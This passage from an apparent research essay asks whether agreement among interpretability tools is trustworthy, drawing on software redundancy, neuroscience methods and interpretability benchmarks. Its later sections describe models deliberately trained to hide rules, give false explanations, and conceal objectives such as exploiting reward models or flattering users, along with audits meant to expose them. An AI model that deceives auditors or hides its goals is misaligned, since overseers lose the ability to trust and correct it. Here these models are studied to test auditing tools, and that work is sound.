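If two tools are positive and the third is negative, the probability with independent errors is 0.34, much lower than for three positives. With the 15 per cent flaw it is 0.59, higher than the 0.45 for three positives. The flaw would have made all three tools positive, so the negative result rules it out. This assumes the flaw affects either all the tools or none, and the effect would be weaker if it affected only some.

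Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, study the same effect in police line-ups. They used error rates from experiments in which volunteers watched a simulated crime and then tried to pick out the perpetrator. The volunteers missed the perpetrator 48 per cent of the time, and Gunn and colleagues estimated that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect about 13 per cent of the time. The paper then assumes that 1 per cent of line-ups are run so badly that each witness has a 90 per cent chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. Under that assumption, if the probability of guilt starts at 50 per cent, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95 per cent. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand has this fault, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

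They connect this to a rule in the Talmud that the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant if its judges unanimously found him guilty. They also show that the effect is less severe when the fault makes tests less accurate but not useless. In that case, confidence falls for a while as unanimous results accumulate, but eventually rises again.

### When repeating a test beats adding a new one

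Sometimes a researcher has to choose between running a second tool and running the first one again. According to what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, more varied evidence gives stronger support, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions to it in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002) and extended the analysis in a 2003 book.

In their model, an instrument either works perfectly, with probability $r$, or produces a positive result at random with probability $a$, whether or not the claim is true. The researcher doesn't know which kind of instrument it is. When $r$, $a$ and the starting probability of the claim are all 0.2, two positive results from one instrument raise the claim's probability to 0.64, while one positive result from each of two independent instruments raises it to 0.56.

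A randomising instrument would rarely give two positive results in a row, so the second positive is evidence that the instrument works, which also makes the first more credible. When both instruments test the same consequence of a hypothesis, as here, one instrument used twice does better than two whenever $(1-r)(1-a) > 1/2$. This requires that the instrument be fairly unlikely to work (low $r$) and seldom give positive results when it doesn't (low $a$).

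A randomising instrument is a poor model of most interpretability tools, which tend to repeat their mistakes. A probe that tracks unusual wording will still track it when the researcher runs it again. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) replaced the randomising instrument with a systematically biased one, which always gives a positive result or always gives a negative one. With the same numbers, a second positive result from the same instrument now leaves the probability at 0.36, while positive results from two independent instruments still raise it to 0.56.

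Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2019), kept the biased instruments and separated two ways evidence can vary. Sources may have different reasons for being unreliable, or they may test different consequences of the hypothesis. Claveau and Grenier proved that sources with completely unrelated reliability always give more support than sources with completely shared reliability. Testing different consequences doesn't always help.

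In one of their examples, an instrument is reliable with probability 0.75 and the hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.50. Each consequence of the hypothesis occurs only 33 per cent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1 per cent of the time if it is false. A first positive result raises the hypothesis's probability to 0.79. If the same instrument then gives a positive result on a different consequence, the probability falls to 0.67, because two unlikely consequences would rarely both occur and an instrument biased towards positive results becomes the better explanation. A second positive result on the first consequence would have left the probability at 0.79. An interpretability researcher could face the same problem after using one tool to check two predictions that would often fail even if the hypothesis were true.

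Claveau and Grenier also looked at sources whose reliability is partly shared, which is probably the usual situation. They found numerically that making the sources slightly more independent can reduce support, however reliable the sources are. When the sources tested fully independent consequences, this happened in at least 12 per cent of the combinations of settings they considered. They warn against reading such figures as probabilities.

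The figures should also be treated with caution because the formula for partly shared reliability gives invalid probabilities for some settings. Suppose each source is reliable with probability 0.95, only 5 per cent of unreliable sources are biased towards positive results, and independence is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula then gives a probability of about −0.003 that one particular source is reliable while the other is biased towards positive results. Some of the reversals might therefore be artefacts, but others occur where all the probabilities are valid, including some for very reliable sources that are almost fully independent.

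Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Osimani and Landes argue more generally, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, that how much consistent results support a claim depends on how we model unreliability. A researcher therefore needs some idea of how a tool fails before choosing between repeating it and using a new one.

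### Biases that push in opposite directions

Agreement can be worth more than it is between independent tools if errors are negatively related, meaning that false claims that mislead one tool are less likely than usual to mislead another. Suppose two of the tools in the running example are both positive on only 3 per cent of false claims, compared with the 9 per cent expected under independence. If they still detect true claims independently, two positive results give a probability of 0.84 that the claim is true, slightly higher than three positive results from independent tools would give.

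This is why Lawlor and colleagues prefer approaches whose biases push in opposite directions. In their example, a study asks bowel cancer patients about a suspected cause and compares their answers with those of other people. If the comparison group comes from the general population, the patients may over-report the exposure because they have thought harder about what made them ill, which would exaggerate the effect. Patients with other cancers are less likely to differ from them in this way, but the exposure might have caused some of those cancers too, which would hide part of the effect. If both comparisons show a clear effect, neither bias can explain both results.

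In interpretability, a probe and an ablation experiment can err in opposite directions. A probe can give a false positive by detecting something that only correlates with the feature, while an ablation can give a false negative if the model has spare copies of the feature. But a crude ablation can also give a false positive.

Lawlor and colleagues also show how approaches that look very different can share a bias. To test whether LDL cholesterol causes heart disease, researchers can randomly assign people to statins, which lower it, or compare people with different variants of the *HMGCR* gene, which affects the same biological pathway as statins. Statins may also change other fats in the blood, and if those affect heart disease, the trial will give a misleading estimate of the effect of LDL. The gene comparison would probably be misleading in the same way. Lawlor and colleagues would not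 count agreement between these two studies as triangulation, and suggest using variants that act through a different pathway.

Writing down the expected direction of each bias can help even when results differ. Lawlor and colleagues compared three kinds of study on blood pressure and heart disease. They expected bias to exaggerate the effect in the observational studies and drug trials, but to have little influence on the genetic study. The effect was nevertheless largest in the genetic study, so bias was unlikely to explain the differences. Length of exposure was a better explanation, because the genetic variants had influenced blood pressure for people's whole lives, whereas the trials lasted less than five years on average.

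### Twenty-seven programs with shared mistakes

Software engineers have tested the independence assumption. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write programs to the same specification, and a system runs all of them and accepts the majority answer. The idea came from hardware, where engineers install spare components in case one wears out. But *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that design faults may not be independent even if wear-out failures are. The flaws of interpretability tools are more like design faults than wear-out failures.

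In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the project with one another. They wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They used a different set for each program so that a common set would not filter out common faults.

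Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already undergone several million tests. Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more of them failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs, a difference of about 100 standard deviations. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

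Programs written by students with different teachers also failed together. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from Irvine failed on every one of those inputs. If the two had failed independently, we would expect fewer than one joint failure in the million tests. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault that Knight and Leveson found involved programs from both universities.

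Knight and Leveson describe two mistakes that several students made. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there. If some claims about neural networks are also harder to test than others, different tools could fail on the same claims even if their designers never copied from each other.

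The experiment used one small problem, programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other programs, and that it means N-version programming may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it never works. They responded to criticism from some proponents of the technique in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They also noted in the original paper that hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to produce varied designs.

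Knight and Leveson could count joint failures only because they had a program they trusted to give the right answers. Interpretability researchers would similarly need to run their tools on claims they already know to be true or false, and count how often all the tools are wrong together. Measuring each tool's error rate separately would not be enough, because in the running example that rate is 30 per cent with or without the shared flaw.

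A large shared flaw would be easy to spot. Given 100 false claims, we would expect three independent tools to all be positive on about three, and tools with the 15 per cent flaw to all be positive on about fifteen. A 1 per cent flaw would raise the expected number only from 2.7 to 3.5, a difference too small to detect reliably with 100 claims. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail. Interpretability rarely needs that much reliability, but the number of test cases still limits how small a shared flaw researchers can rule out.

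## Neuroscience's methods tested on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists, like interpretability researchers, have many imperfect methods and seldom have a known right answer to check them against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording avoided this problem by studying a computer chip as if it were a brain. Engineers know how the chip works at every level, so Jonas and Kording could check each method's results against the truth. They took the idea from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether biologists' methods would let them fix a radio.

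Some of these methods closely resemble interpretability tools. Lesioning part of a brain is like ablating a component of a network. Recording how a neuron's activity varies with some property of an image is like fitting a probe, since both test for a correlation between activity and a label.

### The chip and its behaviours

The MOS 6502 and a close variant, the 6507, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari Video Game System. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several chips, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how the chip's 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect to one another. A simulation based on this wiring diagram gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, so Jonas and Kording could record all of the simulated chip's activity and change any part of it.

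The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The circuit that adds them is made of simpler adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience's methods would lead an analyst towards this layered description.

Jonas and Kording used three video games as behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody played them, because the simulation was too slow and had no working controls. They simulated ten seconds of each, little more than the game starting up.

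### Seven analyses

Jonas and Kording began with the wiring diagram. An algorithm sorted the transistors around three of the registers into groups with similar connections. One group held transistors that store information between ticks of the chip's clock, two mostly held transistors that turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse, and another controlled the traffic between the registers and a shared data line. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflect a mixture of local and wider circuitry, but a neuroscientist would probably report them as several cell types. Although the groups roughly match jobs the transistors do, they don't explain how the chip computes anything.

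Jonas and Kording next tried lesions, forcing each transistor in turn to stay on and checking whether the chip still got far enough to draw the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (These figures add up to 3,511, one too many, so one of them must be slightly off.) Calling some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading, because transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use. A transistor presumably stops only one game because only that game needs its operation while starting up, and Jonas and Kording doubt that the pattern would hold for other games.

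Jonas and Kording then looked at what each transistor seemed to respond to. Neuroscientists do this for neurons with tuning curves, which plot a neuron's firing rate against some property of the stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotted each transistor's spike rate during Space Invaders against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. The paper shows five of them, and none is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness, although an analyst would naturally call them brightness detectors. Jonas and Kording think the tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

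"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" examined how 64 of the chip's transistors worked together during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs were barely correlated, yet a model that assumed the transistors act independently failed badly at predicting how many would switch at once. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong group coordination in neurons, and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. The chip's components interact in a very simple way and still produce this pattern, so finding it doesn't show whether the underlying interactions are simple or complicated.

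Brain scanners and some electrodes measure the average activity of a region, so Jonas and Kording also averaged the switching over patches of the chip. The averages looked much like brain recordings, with different rhythms in different regions and a signal strength that varied with frequency roughly as a power law. In a brain, some researchers would take the rhythms as clues to how regions communicate, and the power law as a sign that the system keeps itself near a critical point between order and disorder. In the chip, both are by-products of the computation and reveal little about where information goes.

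Jonas and Kording also used the averages to test for Granger causality, in which one signal's past improves predictions of another signal beyond what the second signal's own past allows. They applied the test to five regions in each game. It correctly indicated that the decoder influences the status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But it also indicated a link between two halves of the decoder in Donkey Kong, although they work independently, and it missed the real link from the accumulator to the registers in Pitfall. An invariance test that kept only the links found in all three games would apparently have removed the false link, but also the real one missed in Pitfall.

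The last analysis applied non-negative matrix factorisation to all 3,510 transistors together. This method approximates many activity records as combinations of a few underlying patterns, somewhat as a sparse autoencoder does with a much larger dictionary. Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because six gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. This time it would be correct to say that the chip's activity encodes these variables, but that gives little insight into how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording could also name the patterns only because they already knew the signals, whereas a neuroscientist would have had to guess.

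### Would combining the methods have helped?

Jonas and Kording ran their analyses separately and did not test combinations of them. They never checked whether the transistors tuned to brightness were also the ones whose lesions stopped Space Invaders. They also did not run a stimulation experiment, in which a researcher activates a component and traces what changes elsewhere. Forcing a transistor on is similar, but they recorded only whether the first frame appeared. We therefore can't tell from the study how often the methods would have been wrong together.

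The lesion counts allow a rough estimate of how much a lesion adds to the evidence from a tuning curve. Suppose an analyst finds a transistor tuned to brightness, and lesioning it stops Space Invaders from starting. At least 1,560 of the 3,510 transistors have this effect when lesioned, so if tuned transistors are like the rest, at least 44 per cent of false brightness detectors would have it too. Even if every true detector had it, the likelihood ratio would be at most $3510/1560 = 2.25$. If the tuning curve had left a one-in-five chance that the transistor was a brightness detector, the lesion would raise it to 36 per cent at best. The two methods work in completely different ways, but their agreement would mean little because a game failing to start is such a crude outcome. A test of whether the lesion changes only the picture's brightness would be much harder to pass by accident.

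Double dissociation is a standard way for neuroscientists to make lesion evidence more specific. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, describe it as finding that damage to one area impairs function A but not function B, while damage to a different area impairs B but not A. Suppose a patient with damage in one place can't recognise faces but can still read. This might be because recognising faces is harder, so almost any damage would affect it first. That explanation fails if a second patient, with damage elsewhere, can recognise faces but can't read.

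If disabling one transistor stopped only Donkey Kong and disabling another stopped only Space Invaders, the result would be a perfect double dissociation. It would still be false to conclude that each transistor is specialised for its game. The dissociation would rule out a difference in difficulty between the games as the explanation, but it wouldn't show whether "running Donkey Kong" is one of the functions that the chip's work divides into. Jonas and Kording make the related point that lesions would have been more meaningful if the chip had performed the same operation, such as one piece of arithmetic, at every step.

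Five of the other analyses also share a weakness, because the tuning curves, correlations, regional averages, Granger tests and factorisation all use recordings of the same transistors during the start of the same games. None of the five can detect what a part of the chip does if start-up doesn't use it, so their agreement wouldn't be evidence that the part does nothing.

Most of the results were true in themselves, though. Some transistors are necessary for Donkey Kong to start, and others correlate with brightness. The mistakes come when an analyst infers a label or a mechanism from these facts. The study is therefore better evidence that the methods fall short of explaining a mechanism than that they give wrong answers to narrower questions.

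### Brown's imaginary computer

Three years earlier, Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagined several kinds of neuroscientist studying a computer. One uses an EEG cap to measure voltages on the motherboard. Others build a camera that measures the heat from each part. A neurophysiologist inserts a fine electrode into the processor, and a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and compares what each can no longer do.

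In Brown's story, the methods agree rather well. When the hard disk is in use, the EEG researcher finds higher voltages at the disk controller, and the heat camera shows the controller and the disk becoming active together. Computers with broken controllers show weaker correlations between controller and processor. A map of the ribbon cables from the controller to the disk matches the correlations. The researchers correctly conclude that the controller plays a key role in disk access. The lesion study also correctly finds that the video card is necessary for the display.

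None of this would allow anyone to build a disk controller. Brown concludes that neuroscience needs theories of mechanism, and that experiments should test specific hypotheses about how an effect comes about. Brown made up the results, so the story can't show how often real methods would agree. But it is a useful illustration of what we'd learn if they did. All four methods are ways of locating a function, so their agreement would make us confident about which part matters for which task but explain hardly anything about how the part works.

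### Is the chip a fair test?

Neuroscientists were divided. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas recalls that some people at a workshop loved the idea and others accused him of "attacking a straw man". Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains vary, have many redundant circuits and change whenever they learn, and that they evolved over millions of years, whereas a small team designed the 6502. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic, saying it wasn't clear that current methods would ever show how the brain computes.

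Some of these differences make the chip easier to analyze. It is deterministic and has only one kind of transistor, and researchers can manipulate any part of it. Jonas and Kording argue that if the methods fail on something this simple, we have little reason to trust them on a brain. I think their argument mostly holds for randomness and redundancy, which would only make analysis harder.

Sejnowski's better objection is that a chip keeps its software separate from its hardware, while in a brain "the software is the hardware". The 6502 loads each game from memory, so it could never contain a transistor dedicated to Donkey Kong. A brain might well contain cells dedicated to one task, and so might an artificial neural network, because training stores what the network learns in its connections. The lesion study is therefore a weaker warning for interpretability than it first seems. The false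 brightness detectors are more worrying, because a part of any system can correlate with something it doesn't control.

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster proposes the experiment that Jonas and Kording left out. A researcher could vary the voltages on one transistor to learn how it behaves, then do the same for small groups to discover the logic gates, and then for larger circuits such as adders. With the wiring diagram, this might eventually produce the description that engineers want. It is difficult to tell where one module ends and the next begins, and Benster admits this is much harder in a brain.

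Benster also says that a transistor whose activity correlates with a program is likely to be necessary for it, and that this isn't true of neurons. The claim about computers is plausible, but Jonas and Kording never tested it. To support the claim about neurons, Benster cites an experiment on larval zebrafish in which Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues recorded nearly all the neurons and then destroyed small groups that were active during swimming. The effects varied a lot, and destroying one area that researchers had thought important for swimming made the fish swim more often.

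Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods in general on artificial systems whose workings are known. Interpretability researchers have since built neural networks with mechanisms chosen in advance for the same purpose.

### When recording and silencing disagree in a real brain

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) compared two methods on the same brain areas. They trained two rhesus monkeys to watch a patterned patch for about a second and report its overall direction of motion by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from area MT, which responds to visual motion, and from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). Many researchers thought LIP might add up the evidence for a decision, because its neurons' activity ramps up or down as the evidence comes in.

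Neuroscientists measure how closely a neuron's activity follows the animal's choice by calculating its choice probability. They compare trials on which the monkey saw the same stimulus but chose differently. A value of 0.5 means the neuron's activity doesn't predict the choice at all, and 1 means it predicts the choice perfectly. The average was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT, so anyone relying on recordings would have picked LIP as more important for the decision.

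The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, and used electrodes beside the injection to confirm that the neurons had stopped firing. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5 per cent. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7 per cent, which was indistinguishable from no change over 21 sessions. The drug clearly had an effect in LIP, because in a separate task that let the monkeys look at either of two remembered locations, they chose the side opposite the silenced area less often.

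An earlier experiment had found that electrically stimulating LIP did affect decisions about motion, so two of the three methods suggest that LIP matters. Katz and colleagues reject the stimulation result as support for the claim that LIP adds up the evidence, because current can spread to connected areas and other explanations fit the effect.

Another possibility is that LIP does contribute, but other areas take over when it is inactivated. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this, but performance didn't recover gradually within or across sessions, as it might if the brain were learning to compensate. In six extra sessions, they also placed both targets on the same side of the visual field, so that the other hemisphere couldn't easily help, and inactivating LIP still had no clear effect.

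Later work has made their conclusion less secure. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* reports, from experiments with four monkeys, that silencing parietal cortex does impair decisions and that the monkeys compensate on two time scales. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* describes the literature as mixed, since silencing LIP on one side biased choices in some studies and had no effect in another. Perhaps LIP carries a signal about a decision that the brain makes elsewhere, much as a truth probe in Minerva-7B detected information that didn't drive the answer. Or perhaps LIP is one of several areas that can do the job, and silencing it gives a false negative. Choice probabilities would be high in both cases, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

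### Lesions that agree for the wrong reason

Bell and Bultitude describe cases where even different kinds of lesion give conflicting results. After surgeons removed the orbitofrontal cortex (at the front of the brain, above the eyes) by suction, monkeys were bad at learning that a reward had moved from one object to another. Monkeys that lost the same area to an injected toxin had no such problem. Suction also cuts nerve fibres passing through to other areas, but the toxin spares them. To test whether this damage explained the difference, researchers used suction on a small strip chosen to cut those fibres, and the deficit reappeared. The conflicting results were informative because researchers knew how the two techniques differed.

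In another case, two sources of evidence agreed but were misleading. A patient known as HM lost much of his ability to form new memories after surgeons removed his hippocampus and amygdala on both sides, along with neighbouring tissue. In a later experiment, monkeys did badly on a test of recognising objects after surgeons removed both structures by suction, which seemed to confirm that these structures were responsible. But the surgeons could reach them only by damaging the nearby cortex, which was also damaged in HM. Damaging that cortex alone caused similar deficits, and destroying the hippocampus and amygdala with a toxin that spared the cortex caused no deficit on this kind of task. The evidence came from different species and different kinds of study, but both operations had damaged the same cortex.

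### The case for combining lesions with stimulation

Kording, who co-wrote the microprocessor study, later co-wrote a defence of convergent evidence, *Causal mapping of human brain function* (Siddiqi et al., 2022). The paper argues that brain imaging alone can't distinguish a region that causes a symptom from one that compensates for it or is only incidentally connected to it. It recommends that researchers rely more on lesions and stimulation, ideally both together. If damaging a circuit causes a symptom and stimulating the same circuit relieves it, the two results together are stronger evidence that the circuit is involved than either is alone.

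They score each method by how many of seven criteria it can satisfy, adapting a list that epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal. The criteria include whether the cause comes before the effect, whether a larger dose has a larger effect, and whether different approaches produce coherent results. Imaging a resting brain scores 0, targeted stimulation scores 5½, and a combination of causal methods gets the maximum of 6½. These scores describe what a method could establish in a well-designed study, not its error rate. A study could meet every criterion and still have the wrong label for what it found.

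The stronger part of Siddiqi and colleagues' case is that the combination makes a prediction that a single bias would be unlikely to produce. If stimulating a spot makes a finger move, damaging it should make the finger weak. They also point to treatments that grew out of this kind of work, such as deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. A successful treatment is an independent check on the claim that a circuit affects a symptom. Interpretability researchers could run a similar check by using a finding to change a model's behaviour in a new setting.

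Lesions and stimulation can still share errors. Both can affect distant areas through their connections, so both may implicate a spot that matters only because of what it connects to. Siddiqi and colleagues warn about a version of this mistake. When lesions in different places cause the same symptom, researchers often find that all the places connect to one hub. That finding supports only a claim about the network, and researchers would have to lesion or stimulate the hub itself to learn whether it causes the symptom.

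The closest equivalent in a language model is to both delete and add a direction, as *From Directions to Cones* did. There too, one flaw could produce a false result in both tests, since a direction for the word "Yes" would have passed as a truth direction.

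## Tests on neural networks with planted answers

Jonas and Kording could check each method's results because engineers had designed their chip. Nobody designs the inner workings of a language model, so interpretability researchers create a known answer themselves. They train a network to follow a secret rule or to favour one country's interests, hide this from the people using the tools, and count how often they find the right answer with each tool. Safety researchers call such a network a model organism, a term biologists use for species they study in the laboratory.

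In a few of these networks, the experimenters know the circuit, meaning the components and connections that produce a behaviour. Usually they know only the rule or behaviour they trained in, which the network could carry out in many ways. Recovering that rule with a tool shows what the network does, which is easier than showing how it does it.

To test triangulation, researchers need to know the correct answers and record which tools fail on the same cases, as Knight and Leveson did with their programs.

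### Circuits and concepts

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares tools on a common set of tasks, scoring methods for finding circuits separately from methods for finding concepts in activations. The best methods for finding circuits were attribution methods, which quickly estimate the effect of patching each connection, and mask optimisation, which learns which connections researchers can switch off without losing the behaviour.

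Only one group of MIB's test cases, from a collection called InterpBench, has a planted circuit. In the other groups, the score measures how faithfully circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. A circuit can do that well without being the one the model normally uses.

Some researchers have used MIB to test combinations of methods. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined the scores that several methods gave each connection by taking their average, minimum or maximum. Taking the minimum is like requiring every method to agree, since one low score is enough to rule a connection out. They also used a fast method's scores as the starting point for a slower, more precise one. Both strategies improved results notably, and combining various methods, including the two-step one, worked best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*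 (2025), which covers the competition they entered, also reports that combining methods was particularly effective.

These gains are indirect evidence that the methods make different mistakes, because averaging identical rankings would have changed nothing. But the gains don't show how many mistakes the methods share. A connection that every method wrongly ranked highly would still rank highly after taking the average, minimum or maximum.

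Tools that look for concepts can go wrong when two concepts usually occur together. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, varied how often this happened. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then changed the training mix so that, for example, positive sentences were increasingly likely to be about science. They fitted linear probes and several types of sparse autoencoder to activations from two existing models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and scored them by the correlation between each concept and its best-matching probe or dictionary feature. The known answers in this test are the labels on the text, since they didn't plant anything in the models.

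Probes did best until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.9, although their scores were steady only up to about 0.5. Sparse autoencoders mostly did much worse, but one type, trained on differences between the activations of paired sentences, kept its score even when the two concepts always occurred together. The baselines were an autoencoder with random weights, the raw activations, and public autoencoders trained on ordinary text. The public autoencoders did about as well as the best ones trained on the generated sentences.

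The decline could lead to shared errors, since a probe and a dictionary fitted to the same unbalanced sentences could both confuse positive sentiment with science. Mueller and colleagues scored each method separately and did not count the cases that several methods got wrong together, so their study does not measure how well the methods work in combination.

Mueller and colleagues compared a readout with an intervention on the same dictionary features. According to the readout scores, most features responded to only one concept, so they expected that steering with a feature would not affect the other concepts. They set the best-matching feature for each concept to five times its highest activation in the training data and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the effects. The intended concept shifted, but across three types of autoencoder and both models, the average effect on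 it was only 0.25 to 0.84 times the combined effect on unrelated concepts.

Interference between features doesn't explain this, because steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. A better explanation may be that, as Dana Arad and colleagues found, the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. Such strong steering may also have pushed activations into a range where the probes that measured the effects were less accurate.

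### Rules that a model won't explain

An auditor with an interpretability tool can usually talk to the model as well. If the model would reveal its planted rule when asked, the tool could seem to work even though the auditor learned the rule from the conversation. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder and present a benchmark built to remove it.

One test used 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, trained to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. In one scenario, the model decides whether a request violates a policy. The input has ten fields, such as the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and a risk score, and the hidden rule depends on one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some learned no explanation, and the rest learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different fields.

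To test a tool, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 ten of a model's answers, plus the tool's output on those ten inputs, and asked it to state the rule behind the answers. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 new inputs. The table shows how often its predictions matched the model's answers. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

| Information in addition to the ten answers | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
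|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Dictionary features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients measure how much a small change to each input word would change the answer, and relevance patching refines this approach. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer directly into predictions of the next word. Only the two gradient-based methods helped consistently, by about 3 to 5 points. When the rule used four fields, every method scored between 57 and 61 per cent.

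The gains look smaller still next to a baseline that didn't use the model's internals. This program sampled possible decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten answers, and took a vote among them. It scored 78.5 per cent on the models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching. However, it assumed that the rule was a decision tree, which an auditor of an ordinary model couldn't assume.

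Zhong and colleagues also examined what each tool's scores depended on. Whether a field was part of the rule accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but only 2 per cent for the logit lens. Which field was being scored accounted for 47 per cent of the variation for the logit lens, so it tended to score some fields highly whatever the rule was. One way of ranking dictionary features had a similar bias, with 33 per cent of the variation depending on which field was being scored. If two readouts like these agreed that a field was important, they might both be responding to the input and not to the decision.

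Pando also tested models trained to give false explanations. This training cut the accuracy of the agent that read the explanations from 81.8 to 73.1 per cent, but accuracy with relevance patching fell only from 79.4 to 78.7. The agent that read the false explanations also named fields from the false rule more often than chance would predict, at 21.8 per cent against 15.2. With relevance patching the figures were 5.7 and 5.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model's explanation and relevance patching would therefore be a good pair for triangulation, at least against this kind of deception.

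Nobody ran a controlled test of that pair. Each agent in the main comparison received one tool's output, and Zhong and colleagues report only averages. They ran every method on the same ten inputs for each model and have released the models and code, so other researchers could count how often several tools failed on the same model. They also had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours improving the method. The agent started with a version that used both explanations and gradients, and ended with one that used relevance patching and also generated and checked candidate rules. The final version beat relevance patching alone by only 1 or 2 points, mostly within the margin of error, and too many things had changed at once to show what combining the tools contributed.

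### Audits for hidden behaviour

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and to conceal it, then ran a blind audit with human investigators. The objective was to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams did so by inspecting active dictionary features, one of several techniques used in the audit.

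The teams had several techniques available, so it is hard to credit their success to any one technique. The audit also covered only one model with one hidden objective, and a single case can't show how often the tools fail together. Audits with human investigators are hard to extend, because investigators can't repeat an audit after learning the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it, and all then learned not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model and had at most one other tool in each test. After investigating, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success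 if any was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the model. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. All three were behavioural tests in which a second model wrote many varied prompts, for example to make the model under test continue raw text or write the user's next message. Tools that used activations helped on some of the models trained on documents, but dictionary features and the logit lens helped little overall. Steering the model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because steered models often claimed faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them.

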